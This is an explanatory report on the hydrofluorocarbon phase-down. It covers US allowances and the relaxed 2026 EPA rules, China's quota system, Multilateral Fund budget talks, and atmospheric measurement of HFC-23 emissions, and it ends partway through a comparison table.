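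The second part has had a modest start. Companies received about 4,100 tonnes of used HFCs for cleaning and resale in 2023, while producers, importers and recyclers held about 153,000 tonnes in stock at year's end. *Leak Rules Tighten as Threshold Drops to 15 Pounds* (Dykstra, 2026) reports that the federal leak rules began in 2026 to cover systems holding as little as 15 pounds (7 kilograms) of refrigerant.

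### From a national limit to a company's share

One allowance covers one tonne of CO2-equivalent in a given calendar year and expires if unused by the end of that year. Importers must use a consumption allowance for each tonne, and domestic producers must use both a production allowance and a consumption allowance. A shortage of consumption allowances therefore limits domestic production as well as imports.

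The first national limit on consumption was 273.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year in both 2022 and 2023, or 90% of a baseline of about 303.9 million tonnes. EPA then lowered the baseline to about 302.5 million tonnes after companies corrected old data. From 2024 the limit is 60% of the revised baseline, or 181.5 million tonnes.

EPA first sets aside allowances for a few uses that Congress gave priority, such as inhalers and chip-making. It divides most of the rest roughly in proportion to past market share, based on each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019. In 2022 EPA also gave allowances to companies new to the market, many of which received 200,000 each.

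The 2024 cut reduced the consumption allowances of National Refrigerants, one of the largest importers, by 35%, from 19.8 million for 2023 to 12.8 million for 2024. If the company had imported only R-410A, it could have brought in 9,488 tonnes in 2023 and 6,122 tonnes in 2024. If it had switched entirely to HFC-32, it could have imported 18,934 tonnes in 2024, about twice the 2023 figure for R-410A.

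Companies can also trade allowances, but EPA cancels a quantity equal to 5% of each transfer. Transfers grew from 6.7% of the general pool of consumption allowances in 2022 to 12.0% in 2025, according to EPA's draft report *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). Some holders have left the HFC business and transfer their allowances only to make money. First Continental International, by contrast, obtained extra allowances and imported about seven times its original allocation in 2025.

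Importing HFCs in bulk without enough allowances is illegal. AutoZone Parts, for example, ended 2023 with a shortfall of 21,765 allowances, equal to about 15 tonnes of HFC-134a. EPA can cancel, take back or withhold a company's allowances, bar it from trading them, or bring an enforcement case. When the agency takes allowances back, it redistributes them to the other holders, so the offender loses business to its competitors but the national limit stays the same.

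EPA finds shortfalls like this mainly by comparing companies' own reports with their allowances. It also used customs records for a small number of imports in 2023.

### Reported consumption and the limit

The United States has stayed within its consumption limit every year so far. The figures below are in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and those for 2025 are preliminary.

| Year | Limit | Reported consumption | Share of limit used | Stocks at year-end |
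|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 93% | 380.3 |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 93% | 348.5 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 95% | 286.8 |
| 2025 | 181.5 | 170.1 | 94% | 278.5 |

Consumption fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, but the amount of gas reaching customers fell by less because companies were also selling from stock. Adding each year's fall in stocks to that year's consumption suggests that the market absorbed roughly 287 million tonnes in 2023, 234 million in 2024 and 178 million in 2025. The drop in 2024 was therefore only about 19%, and much of the adjustment came in 2025.

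The accuracy of this estimate depends on the stock figures, which EPA has revised heavily. Its Data Hub originally listed stocks of 378 million tonnes at the end of 2023, 30 million more than it lists now.

Much of that stock probably dates from 2021, the last year without a limit. A measure close to consumption rose from 309 million tonnes in 2020 to 461 million in 2021, most likely because companies were buying ahead of the limit. American stocks then fell in 2023, so the United States as a whole was not stockpiling before the 2024 cut, even if companies elsewhere were. Supply seems to have remained ample after the cut, since EPA found standard cylinders of R-410A selling in 2024 for a third of the expected price.

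Importers need no allowances for air conditioners and other products that arrive already filled with HFCs. EPA thinks the United States imports more HFCs in such products than it exports, but EPA does not know how much more. Some of the fall in consumption could therefore come from factories moving abroad or buyers choosing imported machines, which would not reduce the amount of HFCs that equipment in the United States will eventually leak.

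Domestic production was much further below its limit, at 134.5 million tonnes in 2025 against 229.5 million. This gap is weak evidence about the phase-down, because the production limit is based on the large amounts of HFCs that American factories made in 2011–2013, and in practice consumption allowances run out first.

### What ratification added

The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the required two-thirds of senators voting. It attached a declaration that China is not a developing country and required the Secretary of State to propose removing China from the Protocol's list of developing countries. The other parties still treat China as a developing country. The United States deposited its ratification on 31 October, and the amendment took effect for the country on 29 January 2023.

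On that date the treaty limited the country to 90% of its baseline, the same limit US law had imposed for more than a year. The later steps also match, through the final 85% cut in 2036. Ratification therefore did not require deeper or earlier cuts.

Ratification did make the United States answerable to other governments. The country must now report its HFC data under Article 7, and the Implementation Committee can consider any breach. The figures it reports under the treaty may differ slightly from those above because the AIM Act counts imports and exports of used HFCs and the treaty does not, as EPA's *Expanded HFC Data* (2025) explains.

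Membership also spares the United States the trade ban that starts in 2033, which would have been costly for American exporters and for the many companies that buy HFCs from China and India. Membership makes the cuts harder to undo, too. If Congress repealed the AIM Act, the treaty would still require the same reductions, though EPA would have lost its means of making them.

The United States also had rules on destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, before ratification made this a treaty duty. EPA limits a production line's HFC-23 emissions to 0.1% of the weight of the chemical the line is meant to make. Ten American plants reported generating 809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and releasing about 44 tonnes. EPA found that all ten met the standard even though about 5% of the HFC-23 escaped, because the standard compares emissions with a plant's main product rather than with the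 HFC-23 it generates.

### Early court cases

Companies have challenged how EPA uses the Act since the first allowance rule in 2021. EPA wanted to make smuggling harder, so that rule banned disposable refrigerant cylinders and required a QR code on each container so officials could trace it. HARDI, a trade association for distributors of heating and cooling equipment, sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down both measures because Congress had not authorised them. The court let EPA keep counting the HFCs inside blends, which HARDI had also contested. EPA published a notice of the cancelled provisions in September 2024.

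The second case challenged how EPA distributes allowances. IGas, a large importer, objected that EPA had left 2020 out of the years used to set market shares. RMS of Georgia, a refrigerant company, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its lawmaking power by giving EPA so little guidance on who should get allowances. The same court rejected both arguments in August 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a case that sought to curb EPA's powers under the Act, leaving in place a lower-court ruling for the agency (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

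### The rules EPA relaxed in 2026

In 2023 the Biden administration had used the third part of the Act to restrict HFCs in more than 40 kinds of products and equipment. The rule did not make anyone scrap working machines. It applied when a company made, imported or installed new ones. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would reconsider the rule, and in May 2026 it completed the changes, which took effect on 27 July. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the text of the new rule, lists these main changes:

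| New equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket refrigeration systems | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Smaller shop systems with a remote condensing unit | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold storage warehouses | GWP limit of 150 or 300 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Certain cooling equipment for chip-making | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
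| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | Limits from 2026 | Limits from 2028 |
| Home and small commercial air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Deadline for installation | No deadline |

Supermarkets can also expand an existing system's cooling capacity by up to 15% before it counts as new. The looser limits still rule out R-410A, whose GWP of 2,087.5 exceeds even the temporary supermarket limit of 1,400.

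On the same day, EPA proposed to exempt refrigerated trucks and trailers from the requirement to repair HFC leaks. The exemption was still a proposal in early November. The leak rules for other equipment remain in force.

### Would the changes save money?

The government defends the changes mainly on cost. EPA argues that the old deadlines were too short, that some chip-makers faced technically impossible requirements, and that supermarkets would pass savings on to shoppers because their profit margins are only 1–2%. The head of the supermarket chain Kroger said that without the delay it would have to spend capital faster to replace equipment. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also blamed the rapid change of refrigerants for shortages and price rises in 2025, although some in the industry dispute this.

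EPA's estimates of the savings are far lower than the more than $2 billion a year that Trump claimed. The "over $2.4 billion" in a fact sheet from EPA (2026) is a total over many years, and up to $1.5 billion of it depends on the unfinished proposal for trucks. For the completed rule, EPA estimates savings worth $976 million over 2026–2050, or $56 million a year. That is less than 20 cents a year for each American, even if supermarkets and other businesses passed on all of the savings.

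Many equipment manufacturers opposed the delay. They had already redesigned products, refitted factories and trained workers for the original dates. Stephen Yurek, head of AHRI, a trade group representing more than 330 manufacturers, told the Associated Press that the rule keeps up demand for the old refrigerants "while supply continues to fall". John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a trade body that supports the AIM Act, made the same point about prices in *Trump punts climate rule in hopes of lowering food prices* (Chemnick, 2026). He added that the larger grocery chains with sustainability commitments were already well ahead in changing their equipment.

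Environmental groups make the same economic argument. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) told Chemnick that when supermarkets use or leak more of a fixed supply, less is left for other users. EPA accepts much of this argument, conceding in its rule that demand for HFCs may rise, tightening supply and raising prices for users the rule does not help. But EPA put no dollar figure on those costs or on the climate damage from extra emissions, so its $976 million estimate covers only the savings.

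The unchanged national limit restrains the harm to the climate but does not rule it out. In 2025 companies left about 11 million tonnes of the limit unused and held another 279 million tonnes in stock, and they could legally use both to meet extra demand. A supermarket system installed in 2030 with a stronger greenhouse gas may also need refills well into the 2040s, when very little new HFC will be available.

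### Lawsuits from both sides

Trade groups, environmentalists and states have all challenged the 2026 rule in court. HARDI, which had sued in 2021 to weaken EPA's first rule, joined other trade groups in June 2026 in challenging the relaxed one. HARDI called abandoning the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). NRDC filed its *Petition for Review* (2026) on 20 July. The next day, 18 states, Washington, D.C. and New York City also sued, arguing that giving companies more time to stop using HFCs would harm the climate (Stempel, 2026, *US states, New York City sue EPA for relaxing climate rule*).

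Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer whose factory Vice President Vance visited in 2025, is suing for the opposite reason. It says EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The litigation was continuing in November 2026.

### The limits that remain

None of these changes altered the allowance schedule. EPA acknowledges in its fact sheet that it must meet the AIM Act's requirements "unless and until Congress amends federal law". The agency issued the 2027 allowances on 1 October 2026, and the limit stays at 181.5 million tonnes through 2028 (EPA, *HFC Allowances*). The United States also remains in the treaty, and Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) still counted it among the amendment's members in October in *10 Years After Kigali*.

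The limit will be harder to meet from 2029, when it halves to 90.8 million tonnes. As of July 2026, EPA had not decided how to divide the allowances for 2029 and later. HARDI's *EPA Publishes Changes to Technology Transitions Rule Including Warning of Future Restrictions* (2026) predicts that the extra demand from the relaxed rules will probably lead to new restrictions later. Stocks could ease the change for a while, since their 2025 level equals about three years of supply under the 2029 limit. But they may not contain the gases customers need, and their owners decide when to sell.

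## The 2024 freeze in developing countries and China's production quotas

The freeze for Group 1, which includes most developing countries, began on 1 January 2024. China, a member of this group, supplies about 70% of the world's HFCs, according to a chemical industry official cited in *Ozone-depleting substances targeted* (Hou, 2024). China's consumption limit is five times that of the United States, and its production limit is eight times the US limit.

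### How a Group 1 baseline works

A Group 1 country's baseline has two parts, both in CO2-equivalent:

- baseline = average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 + 65% of the country's HCFC baseline

The HCFC baseline is based on figures from 2009 and 2010, and countries measure their separate HCFC cuts against it. The 65% is an allowance that raises the HFC limit, though some summaries misread it as a required cut in HCFCs. A country that makes HFCs also has a production baseline, calculated the same way from its production figures.

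Suppose a country consumed HFCs worth 60 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 40 million. Its HFC baseline is 60 + (0.65 × 40) = 86 million tonnes, 43% more than it was using. If its HFC use stayed at 60 million, it would meet the freeze, the 10% cut in 2029 (a limit of 77.4 million) and even the 30% cut in 2035 (60.2 million). It would not have to use less until 2040, when the limit falls to 43 million.

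The country must also give up its HCFCs, and it may replace them with HFCs. Suppose it was still using 41% of its HCFC baseline, or 16.4 million tonnes, 41% being the average that EIA found for developing countries. If it replaced all of that with HFCs that warm the climate just as much, its total would be 76.4 million tonnes, slightly below the 2029 limit. Demand for cooling is growing fast in many developing countries, and such growth could push the total over the limit.

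### Did high output in the baseline years raise the limits?

Governments and companies knew from 2016 which years would be used to calculate the baselines. If a Group 1 country consumed an extra 30 tonnes in 2022 alone, its three-year average, and therefore its baseline, rose by 10 tonnes. The higher baseline permits a total of 164 tonnes of extra consumption by the end of 2044, more than five times the 30 tonnes consumed in 2022.

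Chinese producers acted on this incentive. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment wrote in its *Explanatory Note* on the draft 2024 quota plan that producers had kept HFCs in fairly plentiful supply during the baseline years to raise their quotas. The ministry had little reason to invent this claim, which makes China's limit look inflated. But it did not quantify the effect, and some of the extra output may have met real demand.

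The ministry sent outside auditors and technical experts to check every HFC producer's 2020–2022 figures. Such an audit can show that a company made the gas it reported, but not that anyone needed it.

The same baseline years probably gave China a looser limit but some small importers a tighter one, because the pandemic disrupted trade and tourism. In 2023 the parties took a decision on countries whose baselines the pandemic had affected.

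### How China divides its quotas

China had used quotas for ozone-depleting substances since 1999, so it already had a system to build on. In September 2021, the month the amendment became binding on China, three ministries added the 18 HFCs to the national list of controlled substances. The environment ministry released its first HFC quota plan on 6 November 2023 and issued quotas to individual companies on 27 January 2024, according to ChemRadar's *Notification on the Issuance of Quotas for the Production, Use, and Import* (2024).

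The system has three kinds of quota:

- A production quota limits how much of each HFC a company may make, leaving aside gas for use as raw material.
- A domestic-use quota limits how much of that production the company may sell within China.
- An import quota limits what a company may bring in.

The method for dividing them appears in the ministry's draft *Implementation Plan for Setting and Allocating HFC Quotas in 2024*. A company's production quota for each gas equals its own average output of that gas in 2020–2022. To find the domestic-use quota, the ministry subtracts a share of national exports:

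- domestic-use quota = production quota − (company's share of national output × average national exports)

Suppose a company made 40,000 tonnes of HFC-32 a year, a fifth of national output, while China exported 60,000 tonnes. The ministry would attribute a fifth of those exports, or 12,000 tonnes, to the company even if it had never exported anything, and let it sell the other 28,000 tonnes of its output at home. The formula therefore favours companies that used to export most of their output over those that sold mainly to Chinese customers.

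Companies received no quota if they had dismantled their plants or if officials had caught them using the plants to make ozone-depleting substances illegally. A factory that opened after 2022 had to obtain quota from existing holders. Importers had more freedom because the ministry issued their quotas in CO2-equivalent, which let them import any HFC, and set aside an extra 20% for newcomers. But imports are only about 1% of what China is allowed to consume.

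HFC-23 has its own rules. Chipmakers use it for etching, and sales for such uses rose from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 tonnes in 2022. Producers therefore apply for the amount they expect to sell and can ask for more twice a year. They must destroy any by-product HFC-23 that they neither sell nor use as raw material.

### What companies may exchange

Unlike American companies, Chinese producers cannot choose their own mix of HFCs, because each quota is for a particular gas. The ministry argued that its long experience with gas-by-gas quotas made them predictable, and that letting producers switch freely between gases could cause sharp swings in output and prices.

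Producers can transfer quota for the same gas to one another, tonne for tonne. Under the draft plan for 2024, a producer applying for its yearly quota could also swap one gas for another, provided the swap did not increase total CO2-equivalent or raise the quota for any gas by more than 10%. HFC-23 was excluded.

A company that gave up 100 tonnes of HFC-125, for instance, would free 350,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, enough for 518 tonnes of HFC-32. It could use all 518 tonnes only if it already had an HFC-32 quota of at least 5,180 tonnes. Giving up 100 tonnes of HFC-32 would free enough for only 19 tonnes of HFC-125.

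The ministry made the rules more flexible for 2025 by adding two chances during the year to swap between gases, as Sunfan, an analyst at Huafu Securities, noted in *2025 Quota Policy Is Gradually Becoming Clear* (2024).

### Do the quotas bind?

China's national plan for 2025–2030, on the government's website, gives baselines of 1,853 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent for production and 905 million for consumption. Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released* gives 2024 quota totals equal to these baselines. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are in tonnes of gas rather than CO2-equivalent, and those for 2026 come from CHEAA, a trade body for household appliance makers.

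| Year | Production limit (million tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Consumption limit (million tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,853 | 905 | Production 1,853 million; domestic use 895 million; imports 10 million (all CO2-equivalent) |
| 2025 | 1,853 | 905 | 791,882 tonnes of HFCs |
| 2026 | 1,853 | 905 | 797,845 tonnes of HFCs |
| 2029 | 1,668 | 815 | Not yet set |

The 2024 quotas formally added up to the whole limit, but the ministry planned to hold some back. It based companies' quotas on what they had made in 2020–2022 and said it would not hand out all of the 65% allowance for HCFCs that year, to avoid adding to an oversupply. It kept the rest in reserve for industries that turned out to need more.

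Judging by the tonnages, much of this reserve probably remains. For 797,845 tonnes of HFCs to equal 1,853 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, their average GWP would have to be about 2,320. That is higher than the GWP of R-410A and much higher than that of HFC-32 (675), which has accounted for much of the recent increase in quotas.

China's reported production was also already significantly below the level it must reach in 2029, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). So the national limit does not yet constrain production, and the first cut, of 10% in 2029, may not either. EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* argues that the freeze leaves China room to increase its HFC use and its emissions.

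Because China also sets quotas for particular gases, a company that has used up its HFC-32 quota cannot legally make more, even if China is below its treaty limit. This is most likely to matter for HFC-32 because air-conditioner makers are switching to it. By early 2025 the ministry had raised the HFC-32 quota by 40,800 tonnes from its level at the start of 2024, according to the broker Guosen Securities. That increase is equivalent to 27.5 million tonnes of CO2, or only 1.5% of the production limit. The 2,000 tonnes of HFC-23 sold in 2022 are equivalent to slightly more CO2.

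### Prices and exports

HFC-32 became more expensive even as its quota grew, according to CHEAA. Investors expected producers to profit from the higher price. In early 2025 Guosen forecast that earnings per share would rise that year by 53% at Juhua and 44% at Sanmei, two large refrigerant makers.

The quotas are probably only part of the reason. Sunfan also pointed to government trade-in subsidies for old appliances, which increased sales of air conditioners, and to new factories that Chinese air-conditioner companies were opening abroad. He expected HFC-32 to reach 80–90% of the refrigerant market for new air conditioners. Producers would normally have met this demand by making more, but under the quotas they had to wait for the ministry to allow it or find another company willing to give up its share.

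The price rises show that supply of a popular gas was tight. They are poor evidence that China was using fewer HFCs overall, because companies had oversupplied the market only a few years earlier and HFC-32 output was still growing.

The split between production and domestic use also affects other countries. In 2024 Chinese producers could sell at most 895 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent at home. The other 958 million, or 52% of the production quota, could legally only be exported. Chinese buyers can therefore run short of a gas while producers still have some that they may sell only abroad. Higher prices did not reach every foreign market at once. R-410A, for example, was still cheap in the United States in 2024.

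The 2024 plan did not require exporters to hold quotas. Since 1 May 2025, the ministry's *Measures for the Import and Export of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2025) have required quotas and licences for both imports and exports of listed substances. The ministry has also tightened control of domestic sales. Except for exports, the national plan allows producers to sell only to registered or licensed buyers. A circular that took effect on 1 March 2026 covers HFCs from production to disposal, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*. These rules should make it easier to trace gas after it leaves the factory, if officials check the records.

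### Concessions for hot countries

The treaty's high-temperature exemption lets a country exceed its limit, but only for certain types of air conditioner, mainly ducted systems and those with several indoor units. To qualify, a country must have averaged at least two months a year, over ten years, with peak monthly temperatures above 35°C. The exemption is separate from the later deadlines for Group 2. Some Group 1 countries qualify for it, while India, the largest country in Group 2, does not.

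Countries have made little use of the exemption, perhaps because most in Group 1 still have room below their limits. The exemption may become more attractive as the limits fall.

India's freeze starts in 2028 and its last baseline year runs until the end of December, so Indian companies can still raise future limits as Chinese producers did. TEAP reported in May that India's HFC production was already well below both the freeze level and the limit after the first cut. TEAP must have used an estimated baseline, since the last baseline year was not over. India's report for 2026, due by 30 September 2027, will allow a firmer comparison and show whether production jumped in the final year.

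### The first cut in 2029

The 10% cut will change little for Group 1 countries like the invented one above. Angola and Eritrea, however, finished 2024 almost exactly at their limits, so they will have to cut their consumption by about 10% within five years. Countries that have already exceeded their limits will have to cut more.

China plans to combine lower quotas with bans on particular uses. From 1 July 2029, carmakers can no longer register new passenger models whose air conditioning uses a refrigerant with a GWP above 150, according to official answers that the Mengcheng county government republished. This rules out HFC-134a, which has a GWP of 1,430. The ban does not affect existing models or cars already on the road, so demand for HFC-134a will decline gradually.

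### Money for developing countries

The Multilateral Fund pays for much of the preparation through national HFC plans. It has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each. For Group 1 countries, these plans cover the steps needed to reach the 10% cut, and second-stage plans will cover the 30% cut in 2035. In small countries that only import HFCs, most of the money goes to fixed administrative costs and training technicians.

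Even a small country needs a licensing system and trained staff, so its costs per tonne are high. Cuba made this point in the July 2026 talks on the Fund's next budget, and the Cook Islands and Samoa supported more attention to countries like theirs. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the budget estimates to cover other needs, such as recovering old refrigerant and monitoring the air.

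The $695 million that the parties agreed on for 2027–2029 is far less than TEAP thought necessary. TEAP's latest estimate, which allAfrica reported during the November meeting, was $1.230–1.692 billion. The agreed sum is 57% of the low figure and 41% of the high one. It is also smaller than the previous budget:

| Source of money (US$ million) | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 |
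| Carried over from earlier years | 428.7 | 335 |
| Interest | 10.7 | none listed |
| Total | 965 | 695 |

New contributions fell by 32%. Nearly half of the new budget is money that the Fund already had.

### Why the estimate was so much higher

Part of the difference comes from what TEAP counted. The parties had told it to estimate the cost of complying with the treaty, so it calculated cuts from each country's baseline rather than from actual consumption. It also treated the 65% HCFC allowance as if countries were consuming that much HFC for repairs. This raised the estimated cost of meeting the limits, even though the allowance makes them easy to meet. TEAP's optimistic assumption about ratification also raised its May estimate.

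Much of the range in TEAP's estimate comes from timing. In May, TEAP offered two schedules for HFC funding. Both total about $2.3 billion for 2027–2035 at the lower cost assumptions, but one puts roughly $270 million more into 2027–2029. A government could therefore prefer the lower figure for those three years without disputing TEAP's estimate of the total cost.

Donor countries thought the estimate was too high. In July, Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States asked TEAP to use actual consumption and to consider how much countries had spent in the past, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent. The United States also accused TEAP of "costing out scenarios that are maximalist".

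China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon took the opposite view. They stressed that developing countries' needs were growing and wanted a budget in line with what TEAP had identified. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, called for an "ambitious replenishment" at the November meeting. After governments agreed on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat described the result as "continued and adequate support".

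The donors have a strong point about baselines, because paying to remove HFCs that a country does not use would not help the climate. The leftover money is weaker evidence. A fund can have money left because countries need little help, but also because they are slow to prepare projects or its committee is slow to approve them. Such delays are plausible for HFCs, since many national plans are only just starting.

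The smaller budget could still limit HFC work. In May, TEAP's lowest estimates were $451 million for finishing the HCFC phase-out and $129 million for running costs, including support for national ozone offices. Paying both in full would leave $115 million for HFCs, a sixth of TEAP's lowest estimate for them. The Fund may well spend less on HCFCs than TEAP expected, but it can't delay that work much, because developing countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5% by 2030. Any HFC projects it postpones would fall into 2030–2032, when TEAP already estimates that the Fund will need $1.1–1.3 billion.

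## How emissions are measured from the air

Scientists can estimate HFC emissions without relying on company and government reports. They measure how much of a gas the air holds and how fast that amount is growing, then work out how much people released. This works because HFCs have no significant natural sources and the main ones last long enough to spread through the whole atmosphere. Specialists call the result a top-down estimate, to distinguish it from a bottom-up estimate, which adds up reports from factories and countries.

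The method works best for estimating global emissions. Identifying which country released the gas is harder and requires a station downwind of the source.

### Measuring a few parts per trillion

Most of the evidence on HFC-23 comes from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a network dating from 1978. Its global totals for the gas depend on five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. An instrument at each station separates the trace gases in an air sample and identifies them by the mass of their molecules. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) reports that each instrument takes up to 12 measurements a day.

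Scientists report the results in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. *IN BRIEF*, a note from the fluorocarbon industry, compares one part per trillion to a square centimetre in the area of Paris.

At such low levels, a slight drift in the instrument could look like a change in emissions, so staff calibrate it constantly. Chemists first weigh out known quantities of HFC-23 to make primary standards. They use these to calibrate other cylinders, which are then used to calibrate the working cylinder at each station. The instrument measures gas from the working cylinder before and after every air sample, and staff check that cylinder against a higher standard once a week. Repeated measurements agree to within about 1%, but the calibration scale itself could be wrong by about 3%.

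AGAGE has measured HFC-23 at its stations since 2007. For earlier years, scientists analysed stored air, including archived samples from Cape Grim in Tasmania.

### Calculating the global total

The calculation is a simple balance:

- emissions = yearly increase in the amount of gas in the air + amount destroyed that year

The average concentration of HFC-23 in 2023 was 36.8 ppt, 0.97 ppt higher than in 2022, according to *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). The gas has a lifetime of 228 years, so about 1/228 of it breaks down each year.

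The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and a mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams. One part per trillion of HFC-23 therefore weighs about 12.4 kilotonnes (kt), or 12,400 tonnes. The balance for 2023 is:

- increase: 0.97 × 12.4 = 12.0 kt
- total in the air: 36.8 × 12.4 = 456 kt
- amount destroyed: 456 ÷ 228 = 2.0 kt
- emissions: 12.0 + 2.0 = 14.0 kt

The published estimate of 14.2 ± 0.7 kt comes from a more careful version of the same calculation, which allows for the time gas takes to mix. Scientists divide the atmosphere into four bands of latitude with three layers each, making 12 boxes. A computer model moves gas between the boxes at rates that vary with the seasons, and the scientists look for the yearly emissions that best reproduce the concentrations measured at the stations.

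Researchers also have to assume how much emissions are likely to change from one year to the next. Stanley and colleagues assumed no change, give or take 2.7 kt. The decline from 2019 to 2022 averaged only 0.8 kt a year, well within that range, so the measurements could still determine the result. The model uses the same winds every year. Stanley and colleagues could not calculate the error this causes, but comparisons with more detailed models for other gases suggest it is small.

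A 3% error in the calibration scale would change the 2023 total for HFC-23 emissions by about 0.4 kt. The rate at which the gas breaks down is much less certain, but an error of about 21% in that rate would also change the total by only 0.4 kt, because so little HFC-23 breaks down each year. The same percentage error would matter more for HFC-134a, which lasts only 14 years. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap of roughly 10 kt a year between measured HFC-23 emissions and emissions from all known sources.

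Two other observations support the global estimate. Most factories are in the northern hemisphere, and gas takes time to cross the equator, so the north has a slightly higher concentration of HFC-23 than the south. That difference fell from 1.40 ppt in 2019 to 1.13 ppt in 2023, much as expected from the fall in estimated emissions. The Canadian satellite SCISAT, which measures HFC-23 high in the atmosphere over the tropics, has recorded an average rise of 1.03 ppt a year since 2012, compared with 1.07 ppt at AGAGE's ground stations.

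### Tracing gas back to a region

To locate emissions, scientists need a station close enough to industry to pick up its pollution. The most important one for HFC-23 is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. The instrument there records the background concentration when the wind brings clean ocean air. The concentration jumps when the wind blows from industrial parts of China, and scientists subtract the background to find the excess.

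For each measurement, they run a weather model backwards to see where the air has been. The model also gives the station's sensitivity to each area, meaning how much a given rate of emissions there would raise the concentration at Gosan. The excess is the sum of every area's contribution:

- excess = (sensitivity to area A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to area B × emissions from B) + …

Suppose the air crossed only area A on Monday, and each kilotonne of A's yearly emissions added 2 ppt at the station. An excess of 10 ppt would mean that A emits 5 kt a year. On Thursday the air crossed both A and B, and the excess was 13 ppt. Each kilotonne of yearly emissions added 2 ppt if it came from A and 1 ppt if it came from B. A therefore accounts for 10 ppt, so B accounts for the other 3 ppt and emits 3 kt a year.

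Scientists combine thousands of measurements with a starting estimate of where emissions occur, then calculate the emissions that best fit both. They call this statistical step an inversion.

### Starting estimates, winds and blind areas

In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) used Gosan's measurements to estimate HFC-23 emissions from eastern China. They started from an estimate of 3.2 kt a year and arrived at 5.6 ± 0.7 kt for 2023. To test how much the starting estimate mattered, they ran the calculation 36 times with different maps, totals and margins of error. The ± 0.7 kt is the spread of those results.

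The final figure is 75% above the starting estimate, so the measurements strongly influenced the result. Adam and colleagues kept the starting total the same for every year, so a change in that total can't explain the fall from about 8 kt in 2018 to 5.6 kt in 2023.

Errors in the winds are harder to rule out, because all 36 runs used the same weather model and data. In the invented example, if each kilotonne from area A added only 1.6 ppt at the station, Monday's excess would mean emissions of 6.25 kt instead of 5 kt. Scientists can test for such errors by using several models, and the results sometimes differ a good deal. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* used two wind models with data from Gosan, and one gave notably higher emissions in 2013 and 2015.

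*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* combined four methods to estimate emissions of HCFC-141b, a gas used to make foam. Its central estimate was that emissions from eastern China rose by 1.0 kt between 2017 and 2020, but the range ran from a fall of 2.9 kt to a rise of 3.8 kt. Global emissions rose by about 3.0 kt over the same years, so eastern China could have caused anywhere from none to all of the increase.

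Researchers using a separate station in Guangzhou estimated eastern China's HFC-23 emissions at 6.7 ± 3.1 kt a year for 2021–2022. This agrees with the Gosan estimate of 4.9 ± 0.7 kt for 2022, but the Guangzhou margin of error is so wide that the agreement only modestly supports the Gosan estimate.

A station also cannot measure emissions from a region whose air never reaches it, and for that region the inversion returns the starting estimate. Gosan is sensitive to emissions from nine provinces and cities in eastern China, including Shandong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, but only slightly to those from western China. Adam and colleagues therefore gave no figure for China as a whole, and national emissions could be higher than their estimate for the east.

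China has stations that could extend monitoring to more of the country. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* used nine sites belonging to the national weather service, including some in the north-west and south-west. The study covered those two industrial gases but not HFC-23.

Regional results also arrive slowly. Estimates of HFC-23 from Gosan for 2008–2019 appeared in 2023, and those for 2020–2023 in December 2024. Adam and colleagues calculated emissions over two-year periods to smooth out unrealistic jumps, but this also makes a sudden change at a factory hard to see.

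### How other HFCs compare with reports

For other HFCs, Article 7 reports give no emissions, so scientists compare their measurements mainly with the emissions that developed countries report each year under the UN climate convention. *Global and European HFC reported emissions*, an industry summary of the Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment, gives these comparisons:

| Region and gas | Emissions measured from the air |
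|---|---|
| United States, all HFCs together | Similar to reported emissions |
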